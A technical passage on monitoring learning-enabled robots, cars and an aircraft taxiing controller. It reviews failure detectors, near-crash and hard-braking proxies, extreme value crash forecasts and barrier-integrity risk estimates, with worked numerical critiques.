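Unfamiliar states, like other changes in the inputs, can be harmless. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) gives the example of a simulated cart that balances a pole. Changing the physical parameters produced unfamiliar states, but the controller did not necessarily break its safety specification.

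Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, built a detector that responds only when performance suffers. Each run has a cost between 0 and 1. For a robot arm the cost could be 0 if it lifts the object and 1 if it doesn't, and for a drone it could depend on how close the drone came to an obstacle. During training, they compute a limit that the controller's expected cost in familiar conditions will respect with probability at least 1 − δ:

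expected cost ≤ average training cost + √R

R = [D + ln(2√m / (δ/2)³)] / 2m

Here m is the number of training environments, and D measures how far training moved the controller from its starting point. If costs in service are too high to be consistent with this limit, the detector reports that conditions have changed in a way that affects the controller's performance. A drone that is insensitive to colour, for example, can fly through a repainted room without setting off an alarm.

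Large failures can be detected in far fewer runs than small ones. If the limit is 0.2 and ten new runs have an average cost of 0.7, a standard inequality shows that the probability of a result this bad in familiar conditions is below 1%. Establishing a rise from 0.2 to 0.25 at the 5% level would take about 600 runs.

The method needs a cost that occurs often enough to measure. With 10,000 training environments and a δ of 1%, √R is at least 0.03 even if D is zero, and a limit of 3% is useless for an excursion risk of one in a million. The airport would need to use a graded cost, such as the smallest distance to the runway's edge during each operation, and show that this distance tracks the risk. It would also need a new limit every time the controller was updated.

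### Predicting failure from successful runs

Farid and colleagues learn a run's cost only after the run ends, but other researchers try to predict failure while it is under way. Their robots mostly learn by imitating human demonstrations, and examples of failure are hard to collect safely, so several groups set their alarms using only successful runs.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, which combines two detectors. The first detects erratic behaviour. The robot repeatedly plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first few and plans again, so consecutive plans overlap in time. At each step, the detector samples many possible plans and measures how much the distribution of the overlapping actions has changed. It raises an alarm when the sum of these changes over the run exceeds a threshold, typically the 95th percentile for successful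 runs. This keeps false alarms near 5% for new runs drawn from the same conditions. The second detector uses a vision-language model to judge from video whether the robot is making progress. It is meant to catch failures in which the robot acts consistently but does the wrong thing, such as putting an object in the wrong place.

Agia tested Sentinel on a real robot that pushed a chair under a table. Sentinel detected all ten failed runs and raised one false alarm in ten successful ones. With so few runs, the true detection rate could be as low as 74%, and the false-alarm rate as high as 39%. In a larger simulated test, two robots closed a box of unfamiliar size. The action detector caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 7% of successful runs. Three detectors measured only how unfamiliar the images were, and they raised false alarms in every successful run.

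FAIL-Detect, which Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) present in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, learns what observations look like in successful runs and scores how far new ones depart from them. The threshold for flagging a failure changes during a run because some stages naturally vary more than others. Xu and colleagues tried several scoring methods on four simulated tasks and two towel tasks with real robot arms. The best method for each test had an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. These figures are optimistic because the best method was picked after testing, while an operator would have to choose one in advance.

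Thresholds set under old conditions also caused problems in the real-robot tests. When the robots met a crumpled towel or one of a new colour, most scores triggered alarms in most runs, sometimes in nearly all the successful ones. Thresholds based on successful runs in the new conditions worked better, but someone must first identify those runs. Xu and colleagues add that many of the successful runs were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm.

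In simulation, Sentinel's action detector usually raised its alarms after an average successful run would have finished. By then, the elapsed time alone would also have shown that something was wrong. Agia acknowledges that Sentinel detects failures as they occur and does not aim to predict them.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a method meant to give earlier warnings. FIPER raises an alarm only if, over the same short window, the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its proposed actions are highly uncertain. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is low when the proposed actions fall into a few clear groups, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, and high when they are scattered. On three simulated and two real tasks, FIPER's balanced accuracy averaged 78%, compared with 69% for FAIL-Detect's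 leading score and 68% for Sentinel's action detector. Its alarms came on average 30% of the way through the time limit, compared with 42% for Sentinel's action detector.

The results depended heavily on how Römer and colleagues combined the signals and set the thresholds:

| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures detected | Successful runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| both signals are high | sensitive | 91% | 35% |
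| both signals are high | conservative | 72% | 16% |
| either signal is high | sensitive | 100% | 95% |
| either signal is high | conservative | 98% | 82% |

FIPER's main results use the sensitive threshold, which its guarantee on false alarms doesn't cover. Requiring both signals removes most false alarms caused by unfamiliar but harmless sights. It also prevents an alarm when the controller is confidently wrong, as with the painted line, because the proposed actions would agree.

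### Braking before a predicted collision

Recordings of what happened next on a drive can also provide labels. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, studied planners that turn camera images directly into a path for the car. Their monitor, RiskMonitor, uses the planner's internal features and leaves the planner unchanged. The stronger version also uses the planned path's position relative to the predicted paths of other road users. They trained it on recorded drives to predict whether the planned path would come within a metre of where another road user actually went in the next few seconds. Unlike most of the robot monitors, it therefore learned from many examples of bad plans, which made up about 8% of plans in the test data.

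They then connected the monitor to the brakes in a simulator of dangerous situations and ran each version 1,000 times. The car stopped whenever the predicted risk exceeded a threshold.

| Collision rate | No monitor | Hand-written rule | RiskMonitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle | 36.6% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Vehicle from the side | 70.0% | 16.8% | 14.8% |
| Oncoming vehicle | 85.2% | 81.6% | 55.6% |
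| Average | 63.9% | 33.3% | 23.7% |

The hand-written rule brakes when the planned path overlaps the planner's own predictions for other road users. It achieved about three quarters of RiskMonitor's reduction, so checking the plan at all accounted for much of the benefit. The learned monitor helped most with oncoming vehicles.

Every scenario in the simulator was dangerous, so the test could not measure how often the car would brake unnecessarily in ordinary traffic. On 50 minutes of recorded driving, Xiong and colleagues set the monitor to raise one false alarm every two minutes, and it detected between 34% and 54% of the episodes in which a plan led to a collision, depending on the planner. When they allowed a false alarm every 30 seconds, it detected 71% to 84%. They don't claim that the system is ready for real roads, and they note that 50 minutes of data is too little to test a rate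 such as one false alarm per hour.

The monitor also depends partly on what the planner has detected. Between 11% and 21% of the collisions involved an object that the planner had missed. At a fixed false-positive rate, the version that uses only internal features detected fewer of these collisions than of the others.

### From single alarms to a trend over months

All of these tests judge alarms one run or one event at a time. An operator looking for drift would want to know whether a rising share of runs with alarms means that failures are becoming more common. That share is

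alarm rate = failure rate × detection rate + (1 − failure rate) × false-alarm rate

Suppose 1% of runs fail and a monitor has FIPER's rates of 91% detection and 35% false alarms. Alarms then occur in 35.6% of runs. If the failure rate doubles to 2%, the alarm rate rises to 36.1%. It rises more, to 36.6%, if failures stay at 1% and a harmless change in lighting raises the false-alarm rate from 35% to 36%.

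Even if nothing else changed, detecting the doubling from the alarm rate would take about 67,000 runs under the evidence rule, compared with about 1,200 if someone recorded which runs failed. A more accurate monitor, with 99% detection and 6% false alarms, would need about 7,000 runs. For aircraft excursions, which are 10,000 times rarer than these failures, almost every alarm would be false, and the trend in the alarm rate would mostly reflect how the monitor behaves in safe operations.

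Other causes can move the trend. Römer and colleagues found that totals accumulated over a whole run, as in Sentinel, identify failures largely because failed runs last longer. If queues made taxiing slower, such a total would rise without any loss of control. Recalibration can also hide a real trend. If engineers reset the threshold every month so that 5% of recent successful runs raise an alarm, the false-alarm rate will stay near 5% even if those runs are getting closer to failure. An operator who wants a trend should therefore compute the scores with an unchanged version of the monitor and store the raw values.

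### When the monitor stays fixed and the controller changes

A monitor that isn't updated can get worse at predicting failure when the controller changes. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) tested this on 434 recorded runs of real robot arms under four controllers that act on camera images and written instructions. A small network learned to predict failure from the controller's internal features during the first runs of one task. The recordings then switched, without warning, to another task or another version of the controller. The fixed monitor's AUROC for ranking failed runs above successful runs of the same task fell from 0.62 before the switch to 0.536, close to guessing, after it.

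A switch changed the controller's weights and usually the task too, so these figures don't isolate the effect of learning. The loss also varied across the four controllers, and for one of them the fixed monitor scored 0.58 both before and after the switch. Still, there is no reason to expect a monitor that reads a network's internal features to remain valid when training alters them. *SAFECAST* (2026) tries to prepare such monitors by training them on deliberately altered scenes. This improved detection in changed conditions but does not restore the formal guarantees under arbitrary changes.

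Jadhav and colleagues instead let the monitor keep learning. After each run, they refitted its last layer using one label, whether the run had succeeded. After a switch, this raised the score to 0.656. The updated monitor was no better than the fixed one in the first ten runs after a switch, but in runs 21 to 30 it scored 0.71 against the fixed monitor's 0.51. When nothing had changed, the updated monitor did worse, scoring 0.56 against 0.62.

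They adjusted the alarm threshold only after successful runs, because only those can produce false alarms, and aimed for false alarms in 10% of them. In one simulated test, adjusting it after every run let frequent failures raise the threshold until the monitor detected only 29% of failures, compared with 94% under the success-only rule. When lighting and objects changed together, the success-only rule still gave false alarms in 19% to 37% of successful runs, above the 10% target.

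This approach works because robot arms fail often and someone records each result. For the taxiing controller, excursions are too rare to learn from, and the outcomes of runs that end in an emergency stop are censored. A monitor of stopping distances is less affected by these problems, because its labels come from the brakes and its predictions don't depend on the controller's internal features.

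## Which frequent events foretell rare accidents, and how is that shown?

Longer stopping distances can reveal within a few stops that an aircraft's brakes have weakened, but they don't show how much more likely the aircraft is to leave the runway. To estimate that increase, an operator needs to know how often frequent events, such as long stops or near misses, lead to accidents.

### Rate times conversion probability

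In the invented example of emergency braking, an aircraft strays from the centreline before it leaves the runway, and most aircraft that stray stop in time. The excursion rate is therefore a product:

incident rate = rate of proxy events × conversion probability

The proxy event here is an aircraft straying far enough to need emergency braking. The conversion probability is the chance that a given proxy event becomes an incident. Incidents that happen without a proxy event need a separate term. The two factors can change independently, as the earlier cases show:

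| Situation | Strays per million operations | Conversion probability | Excursions per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| Controller strays more | 200 | 1% | 2 |
| Controller strays more, brakes improve | 200 | 0.5% | 1 |
| Brakes fail at full force | 100 | 100% | 100 |

The number of strays tracks the excursion rate when only the controller has changed. If better brakes offset the extra straying, the count doubles although the excursion rate stays level. If the brakes fail, more strays become excursions, but the count doesn't change. With the stray as the input and the excursion as the outcome, the probability that a stray becomes an excursion is P(Y|X). A change in that probability is real drift, which no count of inputs can detect.

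A monitor can detect a change sooner by counting a frequent proxy than by counting rare accidents. Under the evidence rule used earlier for excursions, evidence grows a thousand times as fast when the old and new rates are both a thousand times higher. Suppose that one operation in 1,000 brings an aircraft within two metres of the runway's edge, and that one in 1,000 of these close approaches ends in an excursion. If close approaches double, a monitor needs about 12,000 operations to detect the change. At 1,000 operations a day, that takes 12 days, while a monitor that counts excursions would need 33 years.

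Checking the conversion probability is still slow. If it doubled to two in 1,000, an operator would need to see the outcome of about 12,000 close approaches to detect the change, which would take 12 million operations. An alarm after 12 days therefore relies on an assumption that could take 33 years to check against the accident record. The operator needs other support for it, such as an engineering explanation of how a close approach becomes an excursion.

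A change in the mix of proxy events can also change the overall conversion probability. If close approaches are more likely to end in an excursion on a wet runway, a rainy season can raise the excursion rate even if the number of close approaches stays the same. Recording the runway's condition would reveal this change. *Crashes and crash‐surrogate events* models this for road traffic by letting the conversion probability depend on the circumstances of each event. Its predicted crash frequencies were reasonably close to the observed ones, but the data contained only 13 crashes and 38 near-crashes.

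### What makes a measure "leading"?

RAND's *Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* (Fraade-Blanar, Blumenthal et al., 2018) defines leading measures as proxy measures of driving behaviour that correlate with safety outcomes, and lagging measures as the outcomes themselves, such as crashes, injuries and deaths. Leading measures can be estimated from fewer miles of driving because the events are more frequent. A proxy used to monitor drift must also change before the outcomes do, which RAND's definition does not require.

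Fraade-Blanar and colleagues add that the link between proxy and outcome should be equally strong in all circumstances, for instance at high and low speed. In terms of the product, this means the conversion probability should be constant. They also want measures to be valid, reliable, feasible to collect and hard to manipulate.

All the common candidates have trouble meeting these conditions. How often a safety driver takes over from a test car depends partly on the driver's training and tolerance of risk, and counting takeovers gives drivers a reason to avoid them. Human drivers who commit traffic violations, especially failures to yield, have more crashes later, but Fraade-Blanar and colleagues caution that this link might not apply to automated systems. They also note that the link between crashes and hard braking or close approaches to other vehicles depends on the driver's abilities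 and the brakes. A learning controller's driving abilities change when it updates itself, so the probability that any of these events leads to a crash may change too.

The practical response for regulators is to keep counting accidents alongside more frequent events. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, written for the planned British regulator of automated vehicles, recommends combining leading and lagging indicators.

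### Shared causes and matching frequencies

Road-safety researchers commonly judge a proxy by two principles from Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*:

- **Shared causes.** The proxy events and the crashes should have the same or similar causal mechanisms.
- **Matching frequencies.** Settings with more proxy events should also have more crashes, and the association should be strong.

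Guo and colleagues use an example to illustrate why frequent events must share causes with rare accidents to foretell them. In a workplace, a machine injures people's hands, and objects falling from the roof sometimes kill people. Hand injuries are more frequent than deaths, but making the machine safer would not stop objects falling from the roof.

They applied the principles to the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, which recorded ordinary drivers in Northern Virginia for about a year with cameras and motion sensors. A near-crash was any event in which someone avoided a crash by a rapid manoeuvre close to the vehicle's limits. Reviewers watched more than 110,000 clips that the sensors had flagged and confirmed 10,548 of them as safety-relevant, mostly minor conflicts. The analysis used 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes. Near-crashes were 11 times as frequent as crashes, which would make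 a change in their rate detectable 11 times sooner, a useful gain but far short of a thousand times.

Guo and colleagues compared the factors that contributed to crashes and near-crashes, such as drowsiness or an icy road, because they concede that frequency data can't directly test whether the two have the same causes. They found no factor that appeared only in crashes, and the average number of factors was similar, at 2.04 for crashes and 2.14 for near-crashes.

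Crashes and near-crashes did differ in how often the driver reacted. In conflicts with the vehicle ahead, drivers reacted in only 5 of 14 crashes but in all 377 near-crashes. Much of the difference arises because a near-crash, by definition, requires someone to take evasive action. Guo and colleagues don't regard a driver's reaction as a risk factor, so they think researchers can still use near-crashes to study risks such as drowsiness.

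Near-crash counts can be misleading when used to monitor drift. Suppose a self-driving car meets 100 dangerous conflicts, reacts in time to 95 of them, and crashes in the other five. An update then makes it slower to recognise stopped vehicles, so in another 100 conflicts it has 90 near-crashes and 10 crashes. Near-crashes have fallen by about 5% while crashes have doubled, but an operator who counted only near-crashes would conclude that the update had made the car slightly safer.

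Each additional near-crash a driver had was associated with a 23% higher crash frequency. The ratio of crashes to near-crashes differed significantly with traffic density, road curvature and surface condition, so a fleet's conversion probability could change if it moved to busier or more winding roads. The ratio didn't differ significantly by the driver's age or gender, the light or the weather, but 69 crashes are too few to rule out sizeable differences.

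Adding near-crashes to the crash data also made every risk factor look less dangerous than it did in the crash data alone. If a factor tripled crashes but only doubled near-crashes, the estimated risk from the combined data would be about 2.1 times as high with the factor as without it. Guo and colleagues treat such estimates as lower bounds. An operator could do the same, but only if the bias for the new change is in the same direction as for the factors in the study.

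Most of the 69 crashes were also minor. In 36 of them, the car made light contact with something or struck a kerb with a tyre, and nobody called the police. Only five involved a police-reported injury or an airbag deployment. The National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence's *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) re-examined the question using 2,000 near-crashes from a larger study, each rated for severity by reviewers. It found near-crashes useful for modelling events of moderate and high severity. It left to future research whether they are valid for the most extreme crashes, which are the rarest and therefore the ones for which an operator most needs a proxy.

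### Hard braking in California and Virginia

Hard braking is much easier to record than near-crashes because nobody has to watch a video. Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), in *From Lagging to Leading*, tested whether roads with more hard braking have more crashes. They matched ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia with braking events from cars using Android Auto, Google's in-car phone system. The data covered about 166,000 road segments and 1.7 million crashes.

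In *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk*, Arora and Li (2026) define hard braking as deceleration of more than 3 metres per second squared. The 100-Car study required about twice that to flag a clip on braking alone, so the hard-braking count probably includes many firm but ordinary stops. The lower threshold helps make the events plentiful. Li and colleagues found hard braking on 18 times as many road segments as had reported crashes, even though their braking data came from a single month, September 2025.

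Their model predicts the number of crashes on each segment as

expected crashes = miles driven × exp(b₀ + b × log of braking rate + other terms)

where the other terms account for the type of road, the number of lanes, ramps, changes in the number of lanes, and bends. If b is positive, segments with more hard braking have more crashes than otherwise similar segments. The estimate of b was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California, and both were statistically significant.

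If the logarithm is natural, a segment with twice the braking rate has about 17% more crashes per mile driven in Virginia, but only 1.4% more in California. With samples this large, even a tiny association can be statistically significant. Li and colleagues suggest that local traffic, infrastructure and driving habits may explain the difference between the states.

Under the product formula, b would be 1 if every hard-braking event had the same chance of becoming a crash, because doubling the braking rate would then double the crash rate. If b is 0.23, crashes per braking event fall by about 41% when braking doubles, and if b is 0.02, they fall by about 49%. The true relationship is probably stronger, because a month of braking counts is a noisy measure of a road's usual rate, and such noise pulls the coefficient towards zero. The terms for ramps and lanes also account for some of the danger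 that causes the braking. Even so, the results don't give an operator a fixed conversion probability by which to multiply the braking rate.

Arora and Li illustrate the method with a freeway merge in the San Francisco Bay Area, where two ramps force fast traffic to cross within about 100 metres. Hard braking there was about 70 times the average for California freeways, and crashes had occurred about every six weeks for a decade. Because the researchers picked this merge for its high crash rate, it shows only that one known danger spot also had a lot of braking, not how many other segments with heavy braking are safe. Under the California coefficient, 70 times as much braking corresponds to only 9% more crashes, so in the model, most of the merge's danger comes from other factors.

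### Comparing places is different from following one controller

The study compares roads with one another. Its braking data come from one recent month and its crash data from earlier years. Li and colleagues acknowledge that, because of this mismatch, the relationship can reflect only fairly stable factors, such as infrastructure and local driving behaviour. Arora and Li say the results don't support conclusions about the risk of driving behaviour independent of location.

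A drift monitor has to determine whether a controller that starts to brake harder on the same roads has become more dangerous. Comparing different roads can suggest the wrong answer. Suppose a quiet road has one hard stop per 1,000 miles and one crash per million miles, while a busy merge has ten hard stops and five crashes over the same distances. A software update then makes the cars brake sooner and harder in doubtful situations, which raises hard stops by half and cuts crashes by a fifth on both roads. The merge still has far more of both than the quiet road, so comparing the roads would show the same strong correlation as before. An operator who took the extra braking as a sign of danger would reverse an update that had prevented crashes.

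Studies of drivers are a little more relevant to monitoring than studies of roads, because they measure behaviour that precedes crashes. According to *Measuring Risky Driving Behavior Using an mHealth Smartphone App*, young drivers brake hard, accelerate rapidly and turn sharply four to five times as often as adults, and the rate of these events is associated with the likelihood of later crashes. But this evidence compares different drivers, so it doesn't establish that a driver becomes more dangerous when their own rate goes up.

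The most direct test would follow one fleet through many updates and check whether changes in the proxy predicted later changes in crashes. At Waymo's reported injury-crash rate and weekly mileage, the fleet would have about 12 injury crashes a month. The test is feasible, but it would need many months or large changes because chance alone makes such a monthly count vary by about 29%. For runway excursions at one in a million operations, the test could not succeed because the airport would have only about one excursion every three years.

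### Traffic conflicts and time to collision

Hard braking shows how a driver responded, while other proxies measure how close the vehicles came to colliding. Traffic engineers have long counted conflicts, situations where road users come so close that they risk colliding unless one changes course or speed. In the 1980s the US Federal Highway Administration published guidelines for observers counting conflicts by eye at junctions. Cameras and other sensors now do much of this counting.

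The best-known measure of closeness is time to collision, the time left before contact if both vehicles keep their present speed and direction. When one car follows another,

time to collision = gap / closing speed

so a car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has 2 seconds left. A similar measure would suit the taxiing controller. An aircraft whose wheels are 6 metres from the runway's edge and moving towards it at 2 metres per second has 3 seconds before an excursion.

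Time to collision misses some dangers because it assumes that vehicles keep moving as they are. A car travelling two metres behind another at the same speed has an infinite time to collision, although it would hit the car ahead if that car braked. For crossing traffic, the calculation has to include the vehicles' shapes and directions. Salah, Li and Wang (2026), in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, reviewed 56 sources and concluded that no single measure is valid for every kind of conflict. The simple version of time to collision suits cars that follow one another. For crossing paths, analysts often use post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it, but they can calculate it only after the event.

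Analysts must also decide which values count as dangerous. *Latent Class Logit Kernel Framework for Surrogate Safety* (Al-Haideri, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives 1.5 seconds as an example of a limit based on engineering judgement. Its own model, applied to a roundabout, located the sharpest shift towards defensive driving at about 0.8 to 1.1 seconds. The limit determines how many events count as conflicts, and therefore the conversion probability. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) argues more generally that the outputs of such measures depend mainly on their assumptions, not on calibration against observed collisions.

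### Extrapolating from close calls to contact

Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate the conversion probability without any record of crashes. Hydrologists use the same theory to estimate the height of a flood that happens once a century from a few decades of river levels. For traffic, the method treats a crash as a conflict in which the time to collision reached zero, and it works as follows:

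1. Record the shortest time to collision in each encounter.
2. Keep the encounters that fall below a threshold, such as 1.5 seconds, and measure how far below it each one went. An encounter that got down to 1.1 seconds went 0.4 seconds below.
3. Fit a curve to these distances.
4. Extend the curve to 1.5 seconds below the threshold, which is contact.

Theory supplies the form of the curve. For a high enough threshold, and under broad conditions, the chance that a conflict goes more than y seconds below it is approximately

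P(more than y below) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

which is called the generalised Pareto distribution. The scale σ measures how far below the threshold conflicts typically go. The shape ξ controls how quickly the most extreme ones die out. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), and the tail never quite ends. When ξ is negative, the tail stops at a distance of σ/|ξ| and nothing more extreme can happen.

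Suppose the threshold is 1.5 seconds and the scale is 0.3. The conversion probability is the formula's value at y = 1.5:

| Shape ξ | Where the tail ends | Conversion probability | Crashes per 100,000 conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 0.67% | 674 |
| −0.1 | 3 seconds below the threshold | 0.1% | 98 |
| −0.15 | 2 seconds below | 0.01% | 10 |
| −0.2 | 1.5 seconds below, at contact | 0 | 0 |

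Small differences in shape therefore separate a dangerous junction from one where a crash is supposedly impossible. The scale also matters, since with a shape of −0.1, raising the scale from 0.3 to 0.33 more than doubles the conversion probability.

These parameters are hard to estimate precisely. Suppose the true shape is −0.1, so that one conflict in 1,000 ends in a crash. With 1,000 conflicts, the standard large-sample formula typically gives a 95% range of about 0.03% to 0.3% for the conversion probability, even if the curve has exactly the right form. Counting crashes among the conflicts would take about 2.6 times as many conflicts to reach the same precision. Extrapolation therefore helps in this example, but by far less than the thousandfold gain in speed that counting conflicts offers.

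The method detects drift better than a plain count of conflicts because it also uses the severity of each one. If a car has the same number of conflicts as before but they become closer, the fitted scale and the estimated conversion probability both rise, perhaps before any crash. The method can't detect a change that affects only the last step before contact. For example, if the brakes fail only at full force, the mild conflicts look the same as before, so a smooth curve extrapolated from them would not change.

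### Forecasts and recorded crashes

The best test of such a forecast is whether it matches actual crashes. In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) made this comparison at five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds. They simulated the morning rush hour five times at each junction, using a traffic model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real driving. They then fitted extreme value curves to the simulated conflicts to forecast crashes, and compared the forecasts with police records for 2021 to 2023.

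When they fitted each simulated hour separately and averaged the results, all five forecasts fell within the 95% ranges for the true crash rates, compared with only three when they pooled the five hours before fitting. At one junction with a recorded rate of one crash a year, the forecast was 1.79 a year with separate fits and 0.01 with pooled hours. The fitted shapes were also unstable. At another junction, five simulations of the same hour gave shapes between −0.42 and −0.04, a wider spread than in the table above.

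A forecast could also fall within the ranges easily, because each junction had only one to eight crashes in three years. Forecasting 1.5 crashes a year for every junction, without any simulation, would have fallen within all five ranges. Both ways of fitting correctly identified the junction with the most crashes, which is better evidence for the method.

The published forecasting formula also leaves out the number of conflicts in each observation period. It multiplies the conversion probability only by the number of periods in a year. At the worst junction, the pooled curve implies that roughly 0.35% of conflicts beyond the threshold end in contact. At that rate, the forecast of 2.1 crashes a year would correspond to about 600 such conflicts a year, or fewer than one in the five simulated hours, which is far too few to fit a curve. Including the number of conflicts would make the forecasts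 much higher, so their agreement with the crash records is weak support for the method.

Liu and colleagues also tried two alternatives, and both did worse. A conventional simulator with fixed driving rules, which they had not calibrated to the junctions, gave forecasts that were either zero or statistically invalid. Counting crashes in the learned simulation gave zero at some junctions and more than 47,000 a year at one where police had recorded 2.67. The learned model's training data contained many close calls but hardly any crashes, so it could reproduce only the close calls.

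Other studies report high accuracy at predicting something other than recorded crashes. Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025), in *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, applied extreme value models to vehicle movements at 28 sites along Biscayne Boulevard in Miami and report AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.89. They define crash risk as the probability that time to collision falls below a critical threshold, so these scores don't establish that the forecasts would match recorded crashes.

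Extreme value statistics can also show that a set of near misses is the wrong one to extrapolate from. Jonasson's *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* describes two such methods and applies them to the 100-Car data. Both showed a severe discrepancy between crashes in which a car hit the vehicle ahead and near-crashes of the same type. In this type of conflict, drivers reacted to every near-crash but to only about a third of the crashes.

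Al-Haideri and colleagues explain how such a mismatch can arise. Some close encounters result from a lapse, such as noticing a hazard too late, and can end in a crash if the lapse lasts a little longer. Others are deliberate and controlled, such as following closely at low speed. A threshold on time to collision includes both kinds, and a curve fitted to the mixture may not describe the lapses that cause crashes. If an update made a car drive through narrow gaps more often under full control, the number of conflicts would rise and the crash forecast might rise too, even if lapses were no more common. If another update made lapses more common but also made the car keep larger gaps in normal driving, the forecast could fall even though the danger had increased.

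## Can failures of safety barriers stand in for accidents?

Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power analyse safeguards as well as counting near misses, because the counts don't show how well the remaining safeguards work. They map the chain of events that could lead to an accident, measure how often each safeguard fails, and calculate the accident risk from those rates. If they keep measuring while the system is in use, they can recalculate the risk without waiting for accidents.

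### From barriers to accident risk

Denney and Pai draw the chain as a bow-tie diagram, with threats on the left, the hazardous event they can cause in the middle, and the possible accidents on the right. Their example covers taxiing at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk, in low visibility and with no crosswind. The two threats are hidden or hard-to-see runway markings and a controller malfunction that steers the aircraft away from the centreline. Either can cause the hazardous event, in which the aircraft goes beyond the permitted distance from the centreline.

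Four barriers help prevent this: runtime monitoring, a controller failover, redundancy and a perception failover, which disengages the neural network. A fifth, emergency braking, acts once the aircraft has strayed.

A barrier's integrity is the probability that it works when needed. If the barriers fail independently,

P(excursion) = P(stray) × (1 − integrity of emergency braking)

P(stray) is the sum, over all threats, of the probability that the threat occurs times the probability that every barrier against it then fails. The second factor is the conversion probability from the near-miss calculation. Barrier monitoring is meant to measure this factor, while relying on a count of near misses requires assuming that it stays constant.

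### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires developers to monitor whether the claims in their safety case still hold. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains how to do this. The standard defines a safety performance indicator as a metric, supported by evidence, that is compared with a threshold, and a claim in the safety case depends on the result. For the taxiing controller, the claim might be that the perception failover works reliably, and the indicator might allow at most two failures in ten operations.

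A claim counts as violated when its indicator crosses the threshold. But the claim can also be false while the indicator stays within the threshold.

Under UL 4600, developers can't rely on lagging indicators alone. They also need leading ones, such as a count of unexpected fail-safe activations. The standard highly recommends comparing the leading metrics' predictions with later lagging measurements and recalibrating the leading metrics accordingly.

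Developers must also link each indicator's data to the configuration that produced them, which is especially important for learning controllers. Without that link, an operator could pool failures from several software versions and miss a deterioration in the latest one.

### The taxiing example in numbers

In Denney and Pai's worked example, the perception failover succeeded in 24 of 32 tests before deployment, so its estimated integrity is 0.75. They represent the uncertainty with a beta distribution, a curve over the possible values of a probability. Its two parameters here are the numbers of successes and failures, 24 and 8. If each new result is an independent success or failure, updating the curve only requires adding the new counts:

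new estimate = (old successes + new successes) / (old tests + new demands)

A demand is an occasion when the barrier is needed. After deployment, the airport lets the failover start later, and four of the next ten operations fail. The estimate becomes (24 + 6) / (32 + 10), or 0.714.

They insist that the airport keep counting failures by the original requirement. If it counted only violations of the relaxed rule, many failures would go unrecorded.

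The estimated chance that the markings are hidden also rises, from 5% to 6.7%. Together, the two updates raise the estimated probability of an excursion in these conditions from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000. The risk ratio, the current estimate divided by the approved baseline, is 1.49. Both estimates fall in the same category of the risk matrix, so an operator who looked only at the category would see no change.

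The weaker barrier accounts for the smaller part of this rise. Its chance of failure rose by a factor of 1.14, from 0.25 to 0.286, while the chance of hidden markings rose by a factor of 1.33. The product of these factors, 1.52, is slightly above the published ratio, presumably because the other threat in the diagram didn't change.

The airport then permits wider deviations from the centreline, so emergency braking starts later. With its integrity at about 0.96, the estimated risk reaches 2.4 in 10,000, which is 15 times the baseline. This violates the safety target even if no aircraft has left the runway.

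### Testing the example

Four failures in ten demands are weak evidence that the failover has changed. If it still worked 75% of the time, there would be a 22% chance of four or more failures. Denney and Pai derive their alarm threshold by adding one standard deviation to the original estimate, which gives a stricter standard of about 0.825 and a limit of two failures in ten. A barrier as good as the original estimate would exceed that limit by chance 47% of the time.

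The example also counts demands in two ways. When updating the barrier's integrity, it treats all ten operations as demands. When updating the chance of hidden markings, it counts only four, on the reasoning that the markings must have been hidden each time the failover was invoked and failed. Either count can be used consistently, but the results differ:

| Demands in ten operations | Chance of hidden markings | Failover integrity | Rise in risk from hidden markings |
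|---|---|---|---|
| 4 for the markings, 10 for the barrier (as published) | 6.7% | 0.714 | 1.5 times |
| 4 for both | 6.7% | 0.667 | 1.8 times |
| 10 for both | 9.5% | 0.714 | 2.2 times |

The choice matters even more when deciding whether the barrier has changed. If its integrity had not changed, it would fail four times in four demands only 0.4% of the time, but four or more times in ten demands 22% of the time. Four recorded failures are therefore either strong evidence of a change or hardly any, depending on how often the barrier was needed.

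Miscounting demands can also make an unreliable barrier look reliable. The metric calculates successes by subtracting failures from all operations in the relevant conditions, including those in which the barrier wasn't needed. Suppose the markings are hidden in 50 of 1,000 operations and the failover fails in 25 of those 50. Its true integrity is 50%, but the metric gives 97.5%. An airport would have to record each demand separately to avoid this error.

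A barrier can fail its original requirement and still provide some protection. For example, a network that disengages a second late may still leave enough time to steer back. If the risk model treats such a late disengagement as no disengagement, it overstates the danger. Counting failures against the original requirement shows that practice has changed, but engineers need tests or simulations of late disengagement to find out how much the change matters.

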